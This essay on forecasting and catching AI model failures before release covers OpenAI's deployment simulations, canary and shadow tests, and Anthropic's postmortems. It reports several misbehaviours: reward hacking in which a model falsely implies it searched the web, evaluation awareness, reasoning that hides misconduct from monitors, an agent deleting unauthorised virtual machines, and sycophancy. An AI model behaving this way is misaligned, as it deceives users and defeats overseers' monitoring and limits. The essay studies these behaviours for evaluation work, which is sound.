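Predicting the rate itself is harder. Williams and colleagues measure the error as a ratio, so a forecast of 20 per 100,000 is wrong by a factor of 2 whether the true rate is 10 or 40. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Across 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

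Both results are less impressive than they sound, because simply forecasting that each rate will stay the same works about as well. That forecast also gets a high correlation because some kinds of misbehaviour are always common and others always rare. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the forecast of no change. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

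These are some of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses:

| Category | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

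For the formal comparison, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising it made the outcome. If a forecaster gives a rate of $p$ and the grader finds $K$ cases in $N$ responses, the score is

$$-\frac{K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)}{N}$$

and a lower score is better. The simulation had the lower score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse than that of the no-change forecast. The p-value was 0.66, so if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would turn up about two times in three. The study therefore gives no support to the hypothesis that the simulation forecasts rates better than assuming no change.

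A few common kinds of misbehaviour dominate that average. The simulation gained most from its accurate predictions of lying about tools and lost most from its poor predictions of fabricated facts. Without the fabricated-facts category, its average would have been better than the no-change forecast's, and without the lying-about-tools category it would have been far worse. With only 20 categories, the test could easily miss a moderate advantage.

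Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed a lot. It was closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. However, a no-change forecast must be wrong by at least that factor in those 11 categories, so choosing them afterwards favours the simulation. The finding still matters for safety, because developers worry most about large increases, which a no-change forecast can never predict. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% and 54% figures but omits the comparison with a no-change forecast.

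The simulation also beat rate estimates derived from Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047).

### In what sense the forecast was blind

The studies of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, so the researchers could have known the outcomes while they developed the method. To guard against this with GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts and an analysis plan on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April.

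The team therefore made the April forecasts without seeing the outcomes, and couldn't have adjusted them to fit. But it made them more than three weeks after the forecast period had ended, so they don't show what OpenAI could have known when it decided to release the model. The March forecasts are better evidence of that, and they did not significantly beat either the no-change forecast (p = 0.64) or Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13).

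Williams and colleagues found two mistakes in their figures for the competing methods. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, and had miscalculated the estimates from Challenging Prompts. Both corrections made the simulation look worse by comparison. The p-value against the no-change forecast rose from 0.20 to 0.66, and the one against Challenging Prompts from 0.006 to 0.047. They published all three sets of results and say the last p-value should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

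### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 developed a behavior that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The model would do arithmetic with the browser tool that ChatGPT models have for looking things up on the web, then behave as though it had searched the web. A user who asked what share of a town's 41,200 residents had voted might get a correct percentage but wrongly believe that the model had checked a source.

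OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what the developer wanted. It was the most frequent kind of misaligned behaviour that OpenAI found in GPT-5.1, and the only new kind it identified in ChatGPT during the study period.

Williams and colleagues found calculator hacking when they ran their audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1. The conversations came from GPT-5, which did not show this behaviour, so replaying old conversations can reveal behaviour that is absent from them. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, the behaviour was fairly common, and they already knew about the problem when they ran the audit.

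The simulation was much less accurate for the same behaviour in GPT-5.4. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The rate had more than tripled from GPT-5.2's 11.0, while the simulation had forecast a fall of about 85%.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people's conversations have changed since the developer collected them, or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate these, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. If $r(A \to B)$ is the rate when model $A$ continues conversations from model $B$, and $r(A)$ is $A$'s actual rate after release, then

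$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{old conversations}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{artificial conditions}}$$

The two errors can partly cancel. If using old conversations multiplied the estimated rate by 1.5 and the artificial conditions halved it, the forecast would be 25% too low.

The artificial conditions caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the live product, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the artificial conditions must therefore account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the simulation used different software from the live product to generate responses. They say they have since corrected this.

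They also found that rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI changes ChatGPT's standing instructions while a model is in use, so this variation doesn't come only from users. The variation still suggests that the most recent conversations are the best starting point for a replay. A shadow test goes further by using live requests.

OpenAI now compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that errors common to both mostly cancel. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed the same kind of conversation through GPT-5.5 and the new GPT-5.6 Sol. It forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and about the same amount of unsafe content overall. In a check on GPT-5.5, artificial conditions threw off the estimates by a median factor of 1.2 for unsafe content and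 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI tested for changes at a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories, so up to one in ten unchanged categories could appear to have changed.

The same document says that OpenAI skipped the fifth step for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much to check its earlier forecasts fairly. Changes in measurement probably also explain most of the drop in forecast harassment rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast 56 violations per 100,000 responses in April, and the July document forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet OpenAI found no significant change in harassment between the two models.

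### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave better as a result. If the pharmacy's test items all look like exam questions and its chatbot is more careful with exam questions, the suite will understate how often the chatbot fails with customers. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developer intended.

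Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways, using GPT-5.2:

- They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use.
- A monitor searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test.
- Another monitor looked for metagaming, which means any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model.

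The separate copy classified 98.9–100% of runs from traditional tests as tests, along with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It often relied on obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called `solution.py`. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with homework.

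Metagaming appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62–76% of alignment test runs. Explicit statements about being in an alignment test appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2–26.8% of those runs. On all three measures, the rates in the simulation were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use.

The traditional tests here included SWE-bench, a mathematics competition and invented scenarios designed to tempt a model to misbehave. They did not include Challenging Prompts, and OpenAI says its tests drawn from real conversations don't share this problem. So the result shows a benefit from using real conversations, but not from choosing them at random.

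The simulated conversations also came from GPT-5.2 itself, whereas a new model continues a conversation in which another model wrote the earlier responses. The new model might detect the difference in style, and this experiment couldn't show whether it does.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also miss evaluation awareness that the model does not write down, which may matter more for newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. According to Forkast, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

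An evaluator can also try to write artificial tests that look real. Ivanov says his LURE tests, which test for scheming by a model, are indistinguishable from real use. If others confirm this, the approach would suit testing models in dangerous situations that rarely occur in past conversations.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying a conversation is much harder when the model can act. Suppose a programmer asked a coding agent last month to clean up old files on a server. Those files may no longer exist, in which case the candidate model can't repeat the task on the real server. If they do exist, the candidate might delete the wrong ones, and the developer wants to find that out before giving it access.

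OpenAI had another language model play the part of the tools. When the candidate asks to list the files in a folder, for example, this simulator writes what the server would have returned. Williams and colleagues tested the approach on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. They gave the simulator several aids:

- The original run, so that an identical command gets an identical result. This also reproduces failures such as a lost connection, which often prompt misbehaviour.
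- A copy of the code as it was at the time, in an isolated container where the simulator can run commands.
- A database of past commands and the responses to them.
- Read-only access to network services.

In the realism test, a judge based on GPT-5.4 saw the shared beginning of a task and two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to identify the real one. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulation used none of the aids, and 49.5% of the time when it used all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

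A more capable judge might still detect a difference. When OpenAI repeated the comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol, with that model as the judge, the simulated run won 42% of the time. The simulator may have been less realistic for the new model, or the new judge may have been better at detecting simulated runs.

Realistic tool output is useful only if it leads to realistic rates of misbehaviour. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own Codex tasks with simulated tools, OpenAI found that its misbehaviour rates matched the real ones "just about, within error bars". For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation forecast an increase in what OpenAI calls severity 3 actions, which a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI then monitored employees' real use and found increases of a similar size. In one real case, a user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find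 them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 Codex tasks. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests. But OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, and Astra reveals less in its reasoning, so some of the reduction could be due to the monitors missing misbehaviour.

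### A public substitute for private conversations

Outside evaluators can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for allowing their transcripts to be published.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing but not reliable enough for an evaluator to base a single decision on.

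*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the study to five OpenAI models. It found that 95% of forecasts were within about 11 times the real rate, so an individual forecast can be very inaccurate. Replaying WildChat conversations did reproduce calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, even though the conversations took place more than a year before that model existed.

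WildChat was least useful for behaviour involving tools and longer tasks. In the six categories most relevant to these, errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

External evaluators usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. In the five-model study, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0 without that reasoning. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. To grade that behaviour, the grader has to know whether the model doubted its own answer.

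Sheahan and Carroll also ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios, the two rankings were nearly identical (a correlation of 0.97). One explanation is that a model's behavior in everyday conversations gives some indication of how it behaves when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll more cautiously suggest that common faults, such as invented facts, may drive both rankings.

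An OpenAI model was the judge in this comparison and may have favoured OpenAI's models. An older OpenAI model gave almost the same ranking, but it could share the bias. Sheahan and Carroll had no private data from the other developers, so they couldn't check whether WildChat predicts real rates for those developers' models. Developers may also have trained on WildChat, since it has been public for years.

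### Failures too rare to appear

If a failure occurs in a share $p$ of conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in a random sample of $n$ is

$$1 - (1-p)^n \approx 1 - e^{-np}$$

For a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations and a sample of 1 million, $np$ is 0.1 and the developer's chance of seeing the failure at least once is 9.5%. After release, the failure would occur about ten times a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations.

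For a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, $np$ has to be about 3, which takes 30 million conversations. Estimating its rate takes more, because the relative standard error is about $1/\sqrt{np}$. A relative standard error of 20% requires 25 cases, or 250 million conversations.

OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Even at that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no cases.

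Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose that 1% of the pharmacy's conversations mention an overdose, and that a certain failure occurs once in 10 million conversations overall, with 90% of cases in the overdose conversations. The failure rate in overdose conversations is then 9 per million. If the pharmacy draws half of its million conversations from this group, it can expect 4.5 failures there and has about a 99% chance of seeing at least one. To estimate the overall rate, it weights the rate in overdose conversations by 1% and the rate in all other conversations by 99%, then adds the two.

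This works only if the pharmacy knows where failures are likely. Even then, it would almost certainly miss the 10% of failures that happen elsewhere. No sampling method would catch a failure that depends on a new feature, such as letting the chatbot place orders, because no past conversation includes that feature. Williams and colleagues and OpenAI say developers still need tests designed to provoke rare and serious failures.

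### Privacy filters and graders

People tell chatbots things they would not want a stranger to read. OpenAI used conversations only from people who let it use their data to improve its models, removed identifying information automatically, and published only totals. It left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files.

These filters also limit what the forecasts cover. People who opt out may ask about more sensitive subjects, and someone who attaches a medical report may run into different failures from someone who types a question. Removing details can affect the grading too. OpenAI suspected that its privacy filter had led the grader to report fabrications where there were none, possibly more often for one model than for another. If the pharmacy's filter removed the age from "My son is four", nobody could tell which dose was right.

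Graders need very low error rates because the behaviour is rare. Suppose a grader correctly finds every dangerous response about self-harm but also flags one harmless response in 10,000. If the true rate is 4 per 100,000, the grader will flag about 14 per 100,000, of which 10 are false alarms. If a new model halved the true rate, the flagged rate would fall only from 14 to 12.

Checking the forecast after release would not expose this fault, because the same grader would make the same mistakes on the real conversations and the forecast of 14 would appear correct. The fifth step tests only whether the simulation resembles real use, so a developer needs human reviewers to check the grader.

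Finding new kinds of misbehaviour is harder than counting known ones. OpenAI tested whether its coding monitor could do this by removing one category of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still gave 95% of serious cases at least the second-highest rating OpenAI had seen in real use, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3, the rating at which people usually review a case. So a simulation may produce a new and serious kind of failure without anyone reading the transcript.

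OpenAI's staff conducted all the studies of accuracy described here, testing OpenAI's models with OpenAI's graders. Outsiders can repeat the WildChat simulations, but they can't check the rates in private conversations. An auditor with access to a sample of those conversations could grade them separately. Failing that, OpenAI could publish its forecasts before each release and the measured rates a few weeks later. It could also keep a copy of the old simulation and graders so that a change in its methods doesn't again prevent the comparison.

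## Shadow traffic, canary releases and A/B tests

Most of OpenAI's largest forecasting errors came from differences between its simulation and the live product. A developer can remove many of those differences by running the new version inside the live system, first without showing anyone its responses (a shadow test) and then with a few real users (a canary release). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical order for systems in which mistakes are dangerous. The developer starts with offline tests, simulations and replay, then runs a shadow test and a limited canary release, and releases the system fully only after testing its monitoring and the procedure for returning to the old version. Many developers add an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares the two groups.

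| Stage | What the developer can observe | Who bears the risk | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow test | Responses, speed and cost on today's requests | No user gets a bad response, but another system handles their messages | Users' reactions and the results of actions |
| Canary release | Errors, complaints and tool use among, say, 5% of users | Those users | Slight or rare faults, and faults that appear only at full load |
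| A/B test | The average difference between random groups | Whichever group has the worse version | Slow effects, and harm that users don't notice or even like |
| Wider release with a rollback rule | Rare failures and behaviour at full load | All users | Anything that nobody monitors |

A canary release is mainly meant to catch failures, so it can begin with a convenient group such as the company's own staff. An A/B test is meant to show whether the new version is better, so users must be assigned to the two versions at random. If the pharmacy chain gave its new chatbot to younger customers first, a fall in complaints might only reflect their age.

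### What users would have done

A shadow test can find faults that earlier tests miss, because the requests and their timing are real. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports an experiment on upgrades to embodied agents, such as robots. Tests in an isolated environment found 60% of the regressions that the researchers detected before activation, and the shadow stage found the other 40%. One kind of fault, unstable retries, appeared only under live timing. These percentages don't show how many faults got past both stages.

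*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests shadow tests for high-risk uses of language models in clinical software, because these tests put no patient at risk.

But if users never see the new version's output, the developer can't learn how they would have responded to it. Suppose a parent asks about paracetamol for a four-year-old. The old chatbot gives a dose, while the new one first asks for the child's weight. A pharmacist reading the log can judge whether the question was sensible, but not whether the parent would have answered it, guessed the weight or given up. The parent's next message responds to the old chatbot's dose, so the harness has to return the new chatbot to the real conversation at every turn, as in a replay test.

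### Blocking an agent's actions

The harness can let a shadow agent read records, but it must intercept any action with real effects, such as issuing a refund, sending an email or placing an order. Otherwise, if the live agent refunds a customer £20 and the shadow agent does the same, the customer gets £40.

Blocking these actions makes the test less realistic. An agent that tries to order a medicine and receives an error may try again, or report a fault that no real customer would encounter. The harness could return an invented order number, but then it also has to return a matching order when the agent looks it up. With each step, the harness has to simulate more of the outside world, and the shadow test becomes more like the simulation OpenAI built for its coding agent.

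### A fault detector in shadow mode

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a deployment that failed to keep its tests separate from its live records. Wu, an independent researcher, runs a system of AI agents that writes daily digests. He built a detector for cases where the system turns an internal error into fluent but false text, as when it wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis" based on an error page. In shadow mode, the detector's verdicts appeared in their own section of a daily report, whereas in live mode they would lower quality scores and alert a person.

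The detector runs as part of a daily job. Preview runs of that job should have changed nothing, but they saved their scores to the production record. The job's test suite also added invented failures to that record about three times a day for around two months. Wu discovered this only when he collected the evidence for switching the detector on.

Wu had set three conditions before reading that evidence: no recurring false alarm left unfixed, either a confirmed catch or a clean record, and almost no cost on days without faults. The first production run raised a false alarm over star ratings, which about ten sources legitimately repeat. Wu fixed this before the formal shadow period, and the detector then raised no alarms for 26 days. It met the conditions, so he switched it on, with a single setting to reverse the change.

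The detector raised no alarms in 12 days of live operation either. Wu doesn't claim perfect precision, because precision is the share of alarms that are correct and there were no alarms. The 26 days without a false alarm are limited evidence, since they are compatible at 95% confidence with a false alarm about every nine days.

On the first live day, the system added the verdicts too late to affect the scores, although the report listed them as included. A shadow test can't reveal this kind of fault because it never connects verdicts to their consequences. A developer can test the connection separately by planting a known fault and checking that the score falls and the alert arrives.

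### PEAR's four stages

*PEAR* (2026) describes staged testing in a much larger system, a commercial search service with shopping results. AI agents propose changes to how the service arranges those results, and each change can pass through four stages:

1. In offline replay, the old and new versions process the same past requests, and a model estimates how many orders each list of results would produce.
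2. In the shadow stage, they process copies of live requests, and the same model scores the lists.
3. In a rapid online test lasting hours, a small random share of users see the new results, and the team counts real orders.
4. In a longer online test lasting days, larger random groups see the old and new results.

At every stage, the system calculates a confidence interval for the difference between the versions. It moves the change to the next stage if the whole interval is above zero, keeps it at the current stage for more testing if the interval includes zero, and drops it if the whole interval is below zero. A person must approve a change before any real user sees it.

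Data restrictions ruled out offline replay in the reported experiments, so testing began with the shadow stage. The agents ran 454 experimental groups there across three tasks, and 13 candidates (2.9%) moved on. If the system used 95% intervals, about 11 of 454 changes with no effect would have intervals entirely above zero by chance. The comparison is rough because many groups repeated the same settings, but it is a good reason to retest successful candidates on real users.

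The team followed two candidates from one task through all the remaining stages:

| Candidate | Shadow: estimated orders | Rapid test: real orders | Longer test: orders per daily user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +45.88% | +15.48% | +2.73% |
| B | +61.64% | +29.76% | +2.16% |

The stages used different measures, so the shrinking percentages don't show exactly how much the shadow stage overstated the gains. Some shrinkage is normal when a team selects the highest scores. The change in ranking is more informative. B led in the first two stages and A in the last, although the final difference may be due to chance. The shadow stage correctly predicted that both changes would help, but it predicted the size of the improvements poorly.

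Results were worse in another task. Six candidates from the first two phases of the search passed the shadow stage, but none produced a significant gain in the longer test. A third phase produced two more, one of which raised orders per daily user by 3.30%. We can't tell how many good changes the shadow stage rejected, because rejected changes never reached real users. The team could estimate this by sending a few harmless rejected changes to the rapid test.

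Orders are easy to count, but they don't necessarily show that a change was good for users. In an A/B test of a chatbot, users can prefer a version that serves them badly, as they did with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

Even a well-chosen measure may not show which change caused a result. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026), a paper on another search system, reports no separate online effect for its changes because the platform's A/B test combined them with many others. If one change raised satisfaction by 3 points and another lowered it by 1, a combined test would show a gain of 2 points and the company would keep both.

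### How many requests it takes to find a fault

The following invented example shows why a canary release can miss a fault that is easy to recognise. Suppose a new version of the pharmacy's chatbot mishandles 0.8% of requests. Customers complain about 1% of ordinary responses and 10% of faulty ones, so the overall complaint rate rises from 1% to

$$0.992 \times 1\% + 0.008 \times 10\% = 1.072\%$$

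The company wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size, in a two-sided test at the 5% level. With complaint rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each group needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} \approx 310{,}000$$

requests. If the same customer sends several of them, they aren't independent, and the company needs even more.

Suppose a program can recognise the fault whenever it occurs, for example by looking for Thai characters in a response to an English question. The chance of finding at least one case in $n$ requests is $1 - 0.992^n$, which reaches 95% at about 375 requests. This works only if somebody has anticipated the fault and the check is rarely wrong. A check that flags one healthy response in 1,000 has about a 31% chance of raising a false alarm in 375 requests.

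Complaints are more practical for detecting large faults. If the same fault affected 16% of requests, the complaint rate would rise to 2.44%, and about 1,300 requests in each group would be enough to detect the increase.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving a new prompt version 5–10% of traffic and monitoring it for 24 to 48 hours. If the pharmacy handles 100,000 requests a day, a 5% canary receives 10,000 in 48 hours. Comparing complaints about those requests with complaints about the other 190,000 would have only about a 10% chance of revealing the 0.8% fault. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 34 days.

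### Rollback rules

The same paper advises returning to the old version immediately if pass rates or user satisfaction fall. Taken literally, this rule would reject a harmless new version about half the time on each measure, because the two groups' results usually differ slightly by chance.

Requiring a margin before rolling back prevents most of these false alarms. If both versions have a true complaint rate of 1%, the measured difference between them on one day of the pharmacy's 5% canary has a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points. If the company rolls back when the canary's rate is more than 0.3 points higher, a harmless version has about a 2% chance of triggering the rule on a given day, and about a 24% chance over two weeks of separate daily checks. A fault in 10% of requests would raise complaints by 0.9 points and almost certainly trigger the rule on the first day. A single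 confirmed dangerous dose should be enough to trigger a rollback.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) recommends testing different margins and comparison periods rather than using the customary ones. It also notes that traffic may change during the comparison. If a flu outbreak begins on release day, complaints may rise under either version, so the pharmacy should compare the canary with customers who use the old version on the same days.

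Complaints should not be the only trigger for stopping an agent's release. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists alerts for leaked information and an abnormal pattern of tool calls. For example, if the new chatbot starts looking up three times as many customer records as the old one, the company should stop the release even if no customer has noticed.

Restoring the old model may not restore the old behaviour. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends rolling back the whole configuration together, including the data and search indexes the model depends on. If the pharmacy has rewritten its leaflet index for the new model, the old model may be unable to find the right leaflet. Having more than one level of rollback also helps. *FastCI* (2026) describes a system that chooses which software tests to run on each code change. Its developers introduced it in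 four stages, with one setting that could either send new changes back to the old process or switch the system off entirely.

### Anthropic's three bugs in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail how three faults in the systems that run Claude got past these safeguards and reached users within a month. Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Its engineers also made spot checks and released changes to small canary groups first.

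The first began on 5 August, when some ordinary requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went by mistake to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). This initially affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads requests across its servers sent many more to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

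About 30% of people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first. The bug barely affected customers who reached Claude through other companies' platforms. On Amazon's platform, misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished releasing the fix on all platforms on 18 September.

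The second fault came from an incorrect setting that Anthropic deployed on 25 August to servers that use Google's TPU chips. Affected models occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English response might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August. A status notice quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog says it lasted 56.5 hours for Opus 4.1 and ended when Anthropic rolled back a change to its serving software. That rollback did not fix Sonnet 4, which stayed affected until 2 September.

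The third fault came from an attempted repair. Anthropic's software chooses the next token by comparing probabilities calculated on several chips. Differences in numerical precision sometimes made it discard the most likely token, so engineers added a workaround in December 2024. On 26 August 2025 they deployed what they thought was a proper fix and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper bug. A fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but this bug appeared only with certain model settings and certain numbers of requests processed together.

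The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September after reports of similar problems. It couldn't reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change as a precaution. It then replaced the approximate method with an exact one.

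### Why the tests and canaries missed them

Anthropic says its evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. In a 400-item suite, for example, sending 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers would affect about three items. Even if that halved the model's chance of passing them, a 90% score would fall by less than 0.4 points, well within the standard error of 1.5 points. If the harness sent its requests to separate test servers, none would be misrouted.

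Each bug also caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to one cause. Early reports looked like normal variation in feedback, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's routine server change. Privacy rules slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

Anthropic does not say how large its canary groups were or which of these changes went through them. A canary test at the start of August would have had to detect a fault affecting 0.8% of requests, which is about as hard as the pharmacy's task. A different change later raised the share to 16%, so even a perfect canary test of the original change could not have shown how serious the problem would become.

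Anthropic promised evaluations that could better distinguish working software from broken software, and said it would run quality tests continuously on its production systems. It also added a check for unexpected characters to its release process, which directly tests for the second fault. The continuous tests could catch a fault like the first if enough of them followed the same route as users' requests.

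### What happened in 2026

The next spring, Claude Code users complained about declining quality for six weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes in the product, each affecting different users at different times:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to reduce long waits. It reversed the decision on 7 April.
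- On 26 March, it began clearing old reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added instructions to keep responses short, which made Claude worse at coding. It removed them on 20 April.

Once again, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems at first. The new length limits had passed several weeks of internal testing. When engineers tried a wider set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop.

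Two unrelated experiments made the reasoning bug harder to find. One ran only inside the company, and the other hid the bug in most sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Missing bugs this way is a particular risk when a canary group is made up of staff, who may be using a different product from customers.

The change to the default also shows how usage data can mislead. Most users left the setting at medium even after Anthropic added notices about it, so a company looking only at usage data might have concluded that they were content. Anthropic reversed the change because of customer feedback.

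This episode doesn't make clear whether Anthropic kept its 2025 promise. Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that the API, the service through which software sends requests to Claude, was unaffected. That would fit with better monitoring of its production servers, but the postmortem doesn't explain how Anthropic confirmed it or mention the continuous tests. Such tests might not have helped anyway, because Claude Code selects which instructions and history to send to the model, and a test that sends its own prompts straight to the API can't detect a mistake in that selection.

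Anthropic now promises to have more staff use the exact public version of Claude Code and to run a broad suite of tests on every change to its standing instructions. It also promises gradual releases for changes that might make Claude less capable, with "soak periods" in which a change runs for a while before it is released more widely. These measures should make a fault like the length limits easier to catch. A direct check would probably have found the reasoning bug faster than waiting for complaints did. A program could resume an idle session, send several messages and confirm that Claude's new reasoning was still there after each one.

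## Turning incidents into tests

The check on idle Claude Code sessions is easy to design now that Anthropic knows what went wrong. Real failures are a good source of new test items because they are known to happen and at least one user cared enough to complain. But a complaint describes a single conversation, and a suite needs items that would expose the same fault under different wording and in later versions without penalising correct behaviour.

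### From one complaint to 150 items

Suppose a mother tells the pharmacy chain that its chatbot recommended 375 mg of paracetamol for her four-year-old son. The suite already includes a question about a child that age, and the chatbot's current version always gives the right dose, 240 mg.

The company first saves the full record of the conversation, including every message, the model version, the standing instructions, the settings and the leaflets the chatbot looked up. The mother's complaint quoted only the last response. The record shows she had asked about her nine-year-old daughter two messages earlier, and 375 mg is a nine-year-old's dose.

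An engineer then replays the conversation 20 times on the same version, and the wrong dose appears 7 times. Even if it had never appeared, the engineer could not have dismissed the complaint, because a fault that occurs in 1 run out of 50 has about a two-in-three chance of not appearing in 20 runs.

To find the cause, the engineer removes or replaces one element at a time and runs each altered conversation another 20 times. The fault remains without the greeting, without the leaflets, and with ibuprofen in place of paracetamol. It disappears when the conversation never mentions the daughter. If the true failure rate were still 35%, 20 clean runs would happen by luck about once in 5,500 attempts, whereas 5 clean runs would happen 12% of the time. So the chatbot sometimes carries details over from one patient to another, whatever the medicine.

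Two pharmacists each write 50 new conversations in which the customer moves from one patient to another. They vary the medicines, the ages and the number of messages in between. They also write 50 harmless counterparts in which the patient stays the same. In one of these, a father asks about his son and then asks, "How long should I wait before giving him more?", and the chatbot should remember the boy's age. The counterparts catch a chatbot that passes the new test by asking for the patient's age after every message, which would irritate customers.

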